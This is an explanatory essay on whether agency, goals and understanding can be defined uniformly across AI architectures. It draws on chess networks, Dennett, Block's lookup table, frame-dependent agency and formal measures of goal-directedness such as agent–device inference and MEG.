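# Defining agency, goals and understanding for AI systems: one set of criteria or separate criteria for each architecture

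## What is being defined, and for which systems

In everyday use, an agent is something that acts, a goal is an outcome it acts to bring about, and understanding is a grasp of how some subject works. Engineers, philosophers and lawmakers apply all three words to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including systems with very different internal designs. They disagree about whether one definition of each word can cover all these systems or whether each design needs its own.

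Stockfish, a free chess program, chooses its moves using a search procedure written by its programmers. It tries the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, scores the positions at the ends of these lines, and works back to find the move that leads to the best score against good play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to play without a hand-written search procedure. The network takes in a position and a candidate move and estimates the chance of winning. A few lines of ordinary code run it once for each legal move and play the move with the highest estimate. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess.

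A spectator might say that either program wants to win and understands chess. In Stockfish, wanting to win clearly corresponds to code that scores positions and searches for the line leading to the best one. It is less clear what it corresponds to in the network. Ruoss and colleagues trained the network to predict Stockfish's estimates, and they labelled every forced checkmate that Stockfish found as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. Several moves may therefore tie for the top score in a won position. In one game, a small version of the network passed over a mate in three for a mate in five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can switch between winning plans, and it sometimes draws or even loses from a winning position. For live play, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves if all five scored above 99% and Stockfish's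 evaluation confirmed this.

A player like that beats nearly everyone, which is a reason to say it wants to win. But its training rewarded it for getting a number right, not for finishing the game. Whether this matters depends on what "want" means and whether the word has to mean the same thing for Stockfish.

### Three senses of "architecture"

The contrast between the two programs is a contrast in architecture, a word with three common uses.

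Architecture can mean the type of neural network. Ruoss and colleagues' network is a transformer, the type behind today's language models, in which each piece of the input can draw information from every other piece. Convolutional networks, an older type, apply small local filters. Network type is an unreliable basis for defining agency. Ruoss and colleagues described one network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, as convolutional when its makers had not published the details. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe what appears to be the same network as a transformer. Anyone who had defined agency by network type would have had to reverse their verdict on Leela, even though its moves had not changed.

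"Architecture" can also mean an arrangement of designed modules. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has one part that searches and another that scores positions. Programmers wrote the search, but since 2023 a trained neural network has done all the scoring, so even this textbook example of a hand-written program is partly learned.

Lastly, it can mean the software placed around a model. A language model by itself turns text into text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent in this setting as a model plus everything around it that lets it act, and uses "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and determines when to stop. The harness can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, on a set of unfamiliar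 games that come without instructions. The same model, at the same reasoning effort, scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 98.6% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

### What designers know about a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Before training, the parameters do nothing useful. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with a target, and computes a number, the loss, that measures how far off the output was. It then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes those changes. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had about 270 million parameters and was trained for 10 million such steps, each on a batch of 4,096 examples. The examples came from 15.3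 billion pairs of a position and a legal move, each with Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move.

The researchers cut the range from 0% to 100% into 128 brackets and had the network assign a probability to each. For a position *s* and a move *a* the loss was

loss(*s*, *a*) = −Σ *q*(*z*) log *P*(*z* | *s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the brackets *z*, *P* is the probability the network gives to a bracket, and *q* is a target that concentrates on the bracket containing Stockfish's estimate and spreads a little onto its neighbours. The loss is low when the network's probabilities sit where Stockfish's estimate sits.

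That formula is the training objective. The designers know it exactly, and they also know the data, the network type and the rule for changing the parameters. But they did not write the procedure the trained network uses to get from a board to a number. That procedure is spread across 270 million unlabelled parameters, and the objective has no terms for pins, sacrifices or king safety. To find out what the network does with a position, researchers have to experiment on it, much as they would on an unfamiliar organism. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, still describe the internal computation of such networks as "largely opaque".

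The training just described is supervised, meaning that every example comes with its answer. In reinforcement learning, the system is not given answers. It observes its surroundings, acts, and occasionally receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Leela learned from games against itself. Its network has two outputs, a preference among moves and a forecast of the result. During the training games, a hand-written search program used both to explore possible continuations. Training then shifted the move preferences towards the moves the search had explored most, and the forecasts towards the actual results of the games.

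Researchers in this field distinguish model-based from model-free systems. "Model" here means anything that answers the question "if I do this, what happens next?" A model-based system consults such a thing before it acts. A model-free system acts on what it has learned about which actions pay, without working out what they will lead to. Leela in its full form is model-based, because its search uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each move. Two variants that Ruoss and colleagues built show how small the difference can be. In one, ordinary code applies the rules to produce the position after each legal move, and the network scores those positions. In the other, trained to imitate Stockfish's choices, the network names a move straight from the current position. (Both learned from labelled examples, so the reinforcement-learning terms fit them only loosely.)

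These labels describe how the parts of a system fit together, not what a trained network has learned to do internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with the written search switched off. They found that it represented future moves internally and that its choice of move depended on those representations in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. So a system without a written search can still have learned to do part of what a search does.

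### Five possible answers

One answer is to apply a single behavioural criterion to every system. By this criterion, a program wants to win if its moves consistently steer games towards wins, against many opponents and from many positions. Stockfish meets it, and so does the network of Ruoss and colleagues, though less clearly, because it fails to win some games from winning positions. The criterion ignores a system's internals, so it can be used without access to them and will apply unchanged to systems nobody has built yet. But very different processes can produce the same moves, and many people who use the word "want" mean to describe the process.

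They may prefer a single mechanistic criterion, under which a system has the goal of winning if some process inside it represents possible outcomes and selects moves because of where they lead. This criterion can still be uniform, since it mentions neither transformers nor tree search, and both a written program and a learned network could meet it. Judging by its code, Stockfish does. Leela's network is harder to judge, even though researchers have found that it looks ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the right solution appeared in the network's middle layers but not in its final output. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but later layers overrode it in favour of safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activity against that preference, the right move came back in 71.7% of cases. Anyone who proposes a mechanistic criterion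 therefore has to decide whether the process only has to be present or also has to control what the system does.

Separate criteria for each architecture would remove the need to find something all the systems have in common. The goal of a search program might be whatever its scoring function ranks highest, and the goal of a network trained by reinforcement whatever earned it reward. Each rule is easy to state, and an engineer could check it. But Leela and Stockfish both combine a hand-written search with a learned network, and it is not clear which rule covers either. Also, if "wants to win" is defined differently for Stockfish and Leela, saying that both want to win no longer attributes the same thing to both.

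In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a graded profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when it detects dust scores low, but high enough, in their view, to count as a modest agent. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues would score well on expectation and badly on planning, since it cannot keep to a plan from one move to the next. This profile is more informative than a verdict, but someone still has to define what counts as goal-directedness in a vacuum cleaner and in a chess network before grading either one.

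The question may also have no observer-independent answer. "It wants to win" would then be a description that is useful for some people's purposes and not others', with no further fact about the machine for them to disagree about. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational, can lead towards this view.

### What a word means and what shows that it applies

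People debating AI often treat a test that was convenient for one kind of system as the definition for all of them. Chemists can define an acid as a substance that gives up protons and test for one with litmus paper, but turning the paper red is not what makes the substance an acid.

Suppose that understanding chess means having information about how positions develop and using it to choose moves. The largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required the whole sequence of correct moves. That is good evidence of understanding, partly because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data. A program that looked up all 10,000 solutions in a stored file would score 100%, but its score would not be evidence of understanding. Even under a fixed definition, how strongly a test result supports a claim of understanding depends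 on how the system works.

The same definition can also call for different tests. A programmer can learn whether Stockfish looks ahead by reading its code. For Leela, Jenner and colleagues had to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity. Their probe recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela finds a single best line. Both methods test for look-ahead, so needing a different test for each architecture doesn't mean we need a different definition for each. Much of the case for separate criteria seems to rest on confusing tests with definitions. Agreement about a test doesn't settle the definition either, because two people can accept the 92% figure and still disagree about whether a network with that information understands anything.

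The answer may differ for agency, goals and understanding. Agency involves acting, goals concern what behaviour is organised around, and understanding concerns information and its use. A program that predicts protein structures takes no actions beyond its predictions, and Chai and Railton note that people do not usually call such programs agents, but it arguably has some understanding of proteins. The robot vacuum acts, but it arguably lacks understanding. Agency and understanding can also diverge within one network. In 97% of the puzzles where Leela's network discarded the right move, it forecast a better result after that move than after the one it chose. The terms may also apply to different objects, since it is natural to credit a language model with understanding a game, but to credit agency to the model together with the harness that lets it play.

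The choice of criteria affects how people predict a system's behaviour. Someone who credits the network of Ruoss and colleagues with the goal of winning, by analogy with Stockfish, will expect it to take a mate in three, while someone who knows how the researchers labelled checkmates will not count on it. The criteria also determine which systems a rule covers. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent when they catalogued the agents in use at the end of 2024. They used four properties (doing a task without exact instructions, affecting the world directly, pursuing an objective, planning over long stretches) and listed 67 systems. They excluded language models on their own and any product not meaningfully more agentic than the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. A law with the same test would cover products built around a model but not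 the model itself. Comparisons between systems also depend on what counts as the system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed two settings in the harness, so a ranking of models by their skill as agents means little without knowing which harness each model ran in.

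## A thermostat and a giant lookup table

Chess programs are awkward first cases because judging one means considering search, learning and skill all at once. Two simpler machines isolate the disagreement between behavioural and mechanistic criteria. A thermostat behaves so simply that saying it has wants sounds absurd, yet it seems to meet a behavioural criterion for having them. The second machine, which is imaginary, converses as well as a person does by looking up every reply in a stored table. Almost everyone who hears how it works concludes that it isn't intelligent.

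### Dennett's thermostat

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. For example, one can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only the physical stance will work. From the intentional stance, one works out which beliefs and desires the thing ought to have if it is rational, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

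The intentional stance predicts the behaviour of people very well and of chess computers fairly well. It also works a little on a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the room at 20 degrees, believing it is colder, and so turning on the boiler. Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity.

The obvious worry is that the intentional stance would count everything as a believer, even the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs to fit, so the stance added no predictive power.

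But an engineer who understands thermostats gains no predictive power from the stance either. Robert Nozick, another philosopher, raised a similar objection by imagining Martians who can compute the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict people without mentioning beliefs, so it seems that people would not be believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that these Martians would miss something real. A broker can order 500 General Motors shares with countless different movements of finger or voice, and the market will respond to all of them in much the same way. Martians who computed only the actual movement would not know that the others would have worked too. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

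Dennett then asks what separates a thermostat from a richer believer. He first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then withdraws most of them because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so strictly it believes only that some quantity is too high or too low. He then imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer cold from being in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and the number of things its internal states could be about. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, and Dennett then says the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

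He calls the difference one of degree because no single part turned the regulator into a believer. He adds that the difference is enormous, and that we learn very little about how a person works inside from knowing how a thermostat does.

A gradual series can still contain a threshold, and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests where to put one. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but saying that the animal wants food unifies them. A basic thermostat responds to cold in one way, and one mechanical explanation covers every instance, so by this standard we don't need to say that it wants anything. The enriched thermostat probably does meet the standard. This condition considers mechanisms as well as behaviour, but it applies to every system in the same way.

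### Are the patterns real?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) replies to some philosophers who took Dennett to be making belief a matter of taste. It uses pictures made of ten rows of 90 dots, in alternating black and white bars with random printing errors. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts the pattern as real if a shorter description exists, such as "bars, with the following exceptions", even if nobody has found it.

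A standard formula from information theory gives the size of the saving. If each dot has a chance *p* of being the wrong colour, listing the exceptions efficiently takes about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits

plus a few more to describe the bars. With 1% noise that is about 73 bits, and with 25% noise about 730. At 50% it is the full 900, and no pattern remains, even though the same program printed the picture.

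Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and makes fewer errors with much more work. Both get rich from their bets. Taste affects how much error each will accept for an easier calculation, but it doesn't affect whether the bets pay.

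The saving in work can be very large. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, if exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, it turns on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it turns off. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer from on the order of 10¹³ of these cells and program it to play chess. An observer who knew only the rule would have to update trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to predict the next move. An observer who recognised a chess player could predict it by working out White's best move. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly, but she would do far less work.

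On Dennett's account, the thermostat's want is a real pattern, but talk of wanting does little to shorten the description, because the rule "below 20 degrees, boiler on" is already short. Millhouse (2021) objects that it is unclear how realist Dennett's account is. He proposes a stricter criterion, on which a system clearly has a pattern only if a short program could translate its physical states into that pattern. This would exclude systems that count as chess players only under a very convoluted translation.

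### Block's lookup table

Dennett's criterion concerns internal processes only so far as the behaviour requires them. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, tries to show that this is not enough. He criticises the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block first improves the test on the behaviourist's behalf by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition includes a paralysed person who could reply if her body worked, and it excludes a machine that would pass just because the judge asked easy questions. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

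His argument then runs as follows.

1. A person can type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour.
2. So there are finitely many that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large enough team could in principle list them all, perhaps giving every reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
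4. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
5. But it has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". The team thought of every clever reply.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

A stored file of chess solutions fails at the first puzzle it doesn't contain. But Block's machine has a stored reply for every conversation it could be given, so more thorough testing would not expose it as a lookup table.

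The argument depends mostly on step 5. Block supports it with the example of a man who plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant. People stop admiring him once they learn the method, which suggests that "intelligent" never referred to performance alone.

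Block's argument gives only limited support to separate criteria. He also imagines Martians who behave as people do but process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind. This amounts to a single criterion for all architectures, based on how a system processes information, but it is largely unspecified, since he can say only that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing.

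### A table too big to exist

Block quotes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block has a more economical version that stores a tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge supplies 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

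Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because anyone who defines intelligence makes a claim about possible machines as well as actual ones. According to McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Turing never offered a definition. They say he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks.

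Both sides can be right, because they are defending different claims. The table counts against defining intelligence as sensible conversation, but it barely weakens sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence, since nothing in this universe will pass an hour-long test by consulting a complete table. Complete tables do exist for small enough tasks, however. Chess programs can consult them for endings with up to seven pieces, so perfect play in those endings is weak evidence of understanding.

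Dennett responded to Block by amending the criterion to require that a system reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further step of the conversation multiplies the resources needed. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has conceded his main claim. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a smaller lookup table might qualify, but if it must avoid the explosion altogether, human brains might not. Adopting the condition does concede Block's main claim, but a defender of uniform criteria can accept this because the condition is the same for every system.

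McDermott disputes step 5 directly. If researchers one day write a program that models a human mind, automatic rules for optimising programs could transform it into a table of its own responses, without anyone having to invent them. McDermott argues that whatever mental states one grants the original program, one should also grant the optimised version. This undercuts the idea that the intelligence must belong to the programmers. It is less effective against Block's deeper reason, which is that looking things up is too elementary a process. Block had already said that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. The thought experiment does not settle whether the work has to happen at the time of the reply.

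### The dispute in AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have had a similar argument about goals. Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness should depend on behaviour alone. He reasoned that people ask whether a system is goal-directed to predict things such as how safe it will be and how well it will compete with other systems, which depend only on what it does. Two systems that behave identically are equally safe, so if a definition based on their internal workings gives them different degrees of goal-directedness, the difference predicts nothing.

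One published objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow. Doctors predict fevers from infections, but an infection isn't purely a matter of temperature, as a fever is. Goals could likewise cause behaviour without consisting of it. The critic also noted that systems without goals can be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are, and that alignment also requires an account of what humans want, for which a behavioural definition is much less obviously right. Shimi accepted most of this but resisted the focus on humans. He still believed his conclusion but admitted he had no conclusive argument for it.

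His later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, makes a weaker claim. He argues that safety depends on a range of possible behaviours, and that researchers need to know which behaviours it includes. Even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that make the system behave in certain ways. This claim is easier to accept, but Block could accept it too, because it leaves open whether a definition must require anything more.

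The two notions can also coexist. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares them to two ways of classifying automata, simple machines that change state as they read symbols. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to one next state, while in a non-deterministic one it may lead to several. A deterministic automaton that emulates a non-deterministic one is deterministic in mechanism and non-deterministic in behaviour, and there is no further question about which it really is.

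Shimi's preference makes sense for predicting harm, because a complete table of a dangerous system's outputs would do the same damage as the system. But evaluators see only a sample of what a system would do, and its internal processes may be the best guide to the rest. Evaluators would then be using those processes to test for a property defined by behaviour.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to test whether a system only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. The thermostat would do well on a simple test of this kind. If someone turns its dial from 20 to 22 degrees, it starts regulating the temperature towards 22. Block's table has no such setting, so someone would have to rewrite replies throughout the list to give Aunt Bertha a new goal. A criterion that requires a stored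 goal can therefore include the thermostat and exclude the table, while one that requires rich and versatile behaviour does the reverse.

A stored goal also remains when the system fails to achieve it. If someone disconnects the boiler, the room goes cold but the dial stays at 22. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which questions the assumptions behind both approaches, asks how to distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it. A definition based only on the room's temperature could not make that distinction.

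### Agency relative to a frame

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of minimal agency in 2009. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) restates it as four conditions, all of which a system must meet to be an agent. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms that regulate its interactions with the environment, and steer its experience in light of those goals or norms. The original definition treats the last two as a single condition.

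The conditions are the same for every architecture because they mention no materials or type of program, but they are hard to make exact. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tried to do so for simple artificial universes, including the Game of Life. He proposed definitions of entities, actions and perceptions, but not of goal pursuit.

Abel and colleagues argue that judging whether a system meets each of the four conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

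A thermostat's boundary could enclose the box on the wall, the box and the boiler, or both of these and the person who sets the dial. Abel and colleagues give the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Biehl offers a way to draw boundaries that doesn't depend on the observer's choice, by counting something as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles meet this criterion, so it isn't enough to identify agents, and the calculation is infeasible for large systems without approximations. Still, it is some reason to doubt that boundaries must be arbitrary.

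The next question is whether the thermostat is the source of its action. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. For the thermostat, the answer depends on which variables appear in the causal description. The thermostat can look like the thing that decides if the variables are the dial setting, the room temperature and the switch, but if they are a bending strip of metal, a contact and a current, each event merely follows from the one before.

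Goals are too easy to attribute. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the output for 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock can be described as wanting to roll downhill. To exclude such cases, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's appeal to what is useful.

Abel and colleagues use the term "adaptivity" for steering. The thermostat is adaptive if it only has to change its output when the room cools, but not if it also has to change the rule it follows, which always stays the same.

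These arguments are not equally strong. The one about adaptivity seems to depend on an ambiguity, since "adapt" can mean responding to inputs or changing how one responds. Once a speaker specifies the meaning, whether the thermostat adapts is a matter of fact. "Arbitrary" is also too strong a word for the attribution of goals. Anyone may describe the rock as wanting to roll, but as with the lectern, the description predicts nothing new. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could serve as a principle for choosing frames.

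A definition of agency can be uniform even if its verdicts depend on a frame of reference. Physicists use one definition of velocity for passengers and planets, although a passenger sitting in a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform. Likewise, "this system is an agent relative to that frame" can mean the same thing for a thermostat, a chess network and a person. The view of Abel and colleagues is therefore a uniform definition, and it rules out only verdicts that don't specify a frame.

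Physics has a rule for converting a velocity in one frame into a velocity in another. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and they acknowledge that they have not yet defined frames mathematically. Until someone does, a person could judge thermostats in a strict frame and language models in a generous one, which would amount to using separate criteria for each architecture while calling both "agency". A fair comparison needs the same frame for both systems, or a stated reason for changing it.

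## An object moving on a grid: inferring goals from behaviour alone

Dennett holds that a thing has wants when treating it as rational helps to predict it, but he gives no method for calculating how much it helps. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives one for a very simple case. An object moves one square at a time around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An observer sees the grid and every move but knows nothing about the object's internals.

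The calculation compares two kinds of description. A "device" description lists what the object does in each situation, such as turning right whenever it faces a wall. An "agent" description names a function that the object's moves optimise, such as how soon it reaches the red balloon. Both labels apply to the description, not the mechanism. For example, the Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without any search. Describing this network as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think the network strongly invites an agent description, even though it only reacts to the board. A falling stone is better described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already predict.

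### Bayes' rule for agents and devices

The observer begins by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | moves) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability of the observed moves if the object is some agent or other, and *D* is their probability if it is some device or other. Each is a weighted average:

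*A* = Σ *w*(*u*) P(moves | *u*)  and  *D* = Σ *w*(*d*) P(moves | *d*)

Here *u* runs over the possible goals and *d* over the possible rules. The weights *w* are the observer's prior probabilities and add up to 1 in each sum.

In the experiments, a device's next move could depend only on its last move and the kind of square ahead. That makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ strict rules. Devices could also be erratic, and the researchers treated every possible set of chances for the four moves as equally likely. If a situation came up *n* times, and the object went up *a* times, down *b* times, left *c* times and right *e* times, that situation multiplies *D* by

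3! *a*! *b*! *c*! *e*! / (*n* + 3)!

An agent had one of four goals, the balloons, each with a weight of 1/4. It could make mistakes too, and every error rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For an agent that made *T* moves, *k* of which were among the best available for its goal,

P(moves | *u*) = (1/*m*₁)(1/*m*₂)…(1/*m*_T) × *k*! (*T* − *k*)! / (*T* + 1)!

where *m* is the number of equally good moves at that step or, if the object made a mistake there, the number of mistakes it could have made.

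### The same path with a wall added

Suppose a room is eight squares wide and five high, and the candidate goals are its four corners. The object starts on the bottom row, one square in from the left and facing right. It moves right six times and ends in the bottom right corner.

If the object is a device, it met the same situation six times and did the same thing each time, so *D* = 3! 6!/9! = 1/84, or about 0.012. If it is an agent heading for that corner, it had only one best move at each step and always took it, so the probability of its moves is 1/7. The other corners explain the path badly, so averaging over all four lowers this to *A* ≈ 0.037. The probability that the object is an agent is then 76%. It is not higher because "always go right" also explains the path well.

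With a wall now on the fifth square of the bottom row, the object might make the same six moves, taking two steps and then pushing against the wall four times. Or it might step up, move past the wall, come back down and continue to the corner in eight moves, the fewest possible.

| What the object does | *D* | *A* | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six moves right, no wall | 0.0119 | 0.0369 | 76% |
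| The same six moves, wall in the way | 0.0029 | 0.0006 | 18% |
| Eight moves, going round the wall | 0.00006 | 0.0035 | 98% |

In the empty room, an object that seeks the corner and one that always goes right make identical moves, so no formula applied to those moves could tell them apart. With the wall in place, the two descriptions predict different moves, so the object's behaviour can show which one fits.

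The 18% support for "agent" seems high for an object pushing against a wall. About 90% of it comes from the possibility that the object is an agent whose goal is the top left corner and that gets every move wrong. The priors treat all error rates as equally likely, so an agent that nearly always errs starts out as plausible as one that hardly ever does. If the observer rules out error rates above one half, the 18% falls to under 1%.

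### What the grid experiments found

Orseau and colleagues' verdicts mostly match intuition. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, as was one that turned whenever it met a wall. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent, by odds of over 900 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as an agent because few rules would have led to a balloon so hard to reach.

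The answer depends on the observer's assumptions. When one object made 100 random moves, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But the device description gave those moves a lower probability than a fair four-sided die would have, and the agent description gave them a slightly lower one still. The formula compares only these two descriptions, so it can favour one even when both fit poorly.

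Another object headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course for the green one. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the object is much more likely to be a device. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, the same path made the object almost certainly an agent. They accept that the result depends on such assumptions, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

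### Why simple goals need an advantage

With four balloons, the list of possible goals is short. If the observer allows any goal, the agent description can fit any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised this problem against the argument that highly capable AI systems must pursue goals. That argument starts from theorems in decision theory, which show that anything with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a function that assigns a number to each outcome. Shah replied that every possible behaviour fits this description. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that a utility function could always exist that rates the actual history above any other. For example, the object pushing against the wall is perfectly rational if its goal is to push against the wall at exactly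 the moments when it does.

The usual remedy is to give more weight to goals that are simple to state. Suppose a goal that takes *ℓ* bits to write down gets a weight of 2^−*ℓ*. Naming one of four corners takes 2 bits, so each corner gets 1/4. A goal tailored to six particular moves has to list them, at 2 bits each, so it gets 2^−12, or 1/4096. That is also the chance of guessing all six moves at random, so Shah's tailored goal predicts them no better than guessing does. A corner is a useful hypothesis because it takes only 2 bits to state and predicts all six moves, and it would predict sixty in a longer room.

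This answers Shah's argument for the grid, but it introduces new choices. The number of bits depends on the description language, which matters little for long histories but a great deal for short ones. Comparing devices and agents fairly is also difficult. If devices can be any computer program, weighted by length, some will contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they use. But they don't penalise agents for planning time, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting goals by 2^−2*ℓ* instead of 2^−*ℓ*, though nothing about the object itself supports the extra factor of two.

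### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the comparison between agents and devices with a score. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then goes left or right. The calculation has three steps.

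1. Choose a decision to explain (which way the mouse goes) and a utility function *U* (+1 if it gets the cheese, −1 if not).
2. For every level of success that is possible on average, find the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible in all other respects. These policies are noisy optimisers of *U*. They assume a goal and a level of competence and nothing else.
3. Find the noisy optimiser that best predicts what the mouse does, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

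For a single decision, the noisy optimisers have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is its choice, and the sum runs over all the choices *d*′ it could make. The number β measures how strongly it favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The score of a policy π is then

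MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, *n* is the number of options at each, and E_π is an average over what the system actually does. The same formula holds for tasks with many steps, except that π_β must then allow for the later consequences of each choice.

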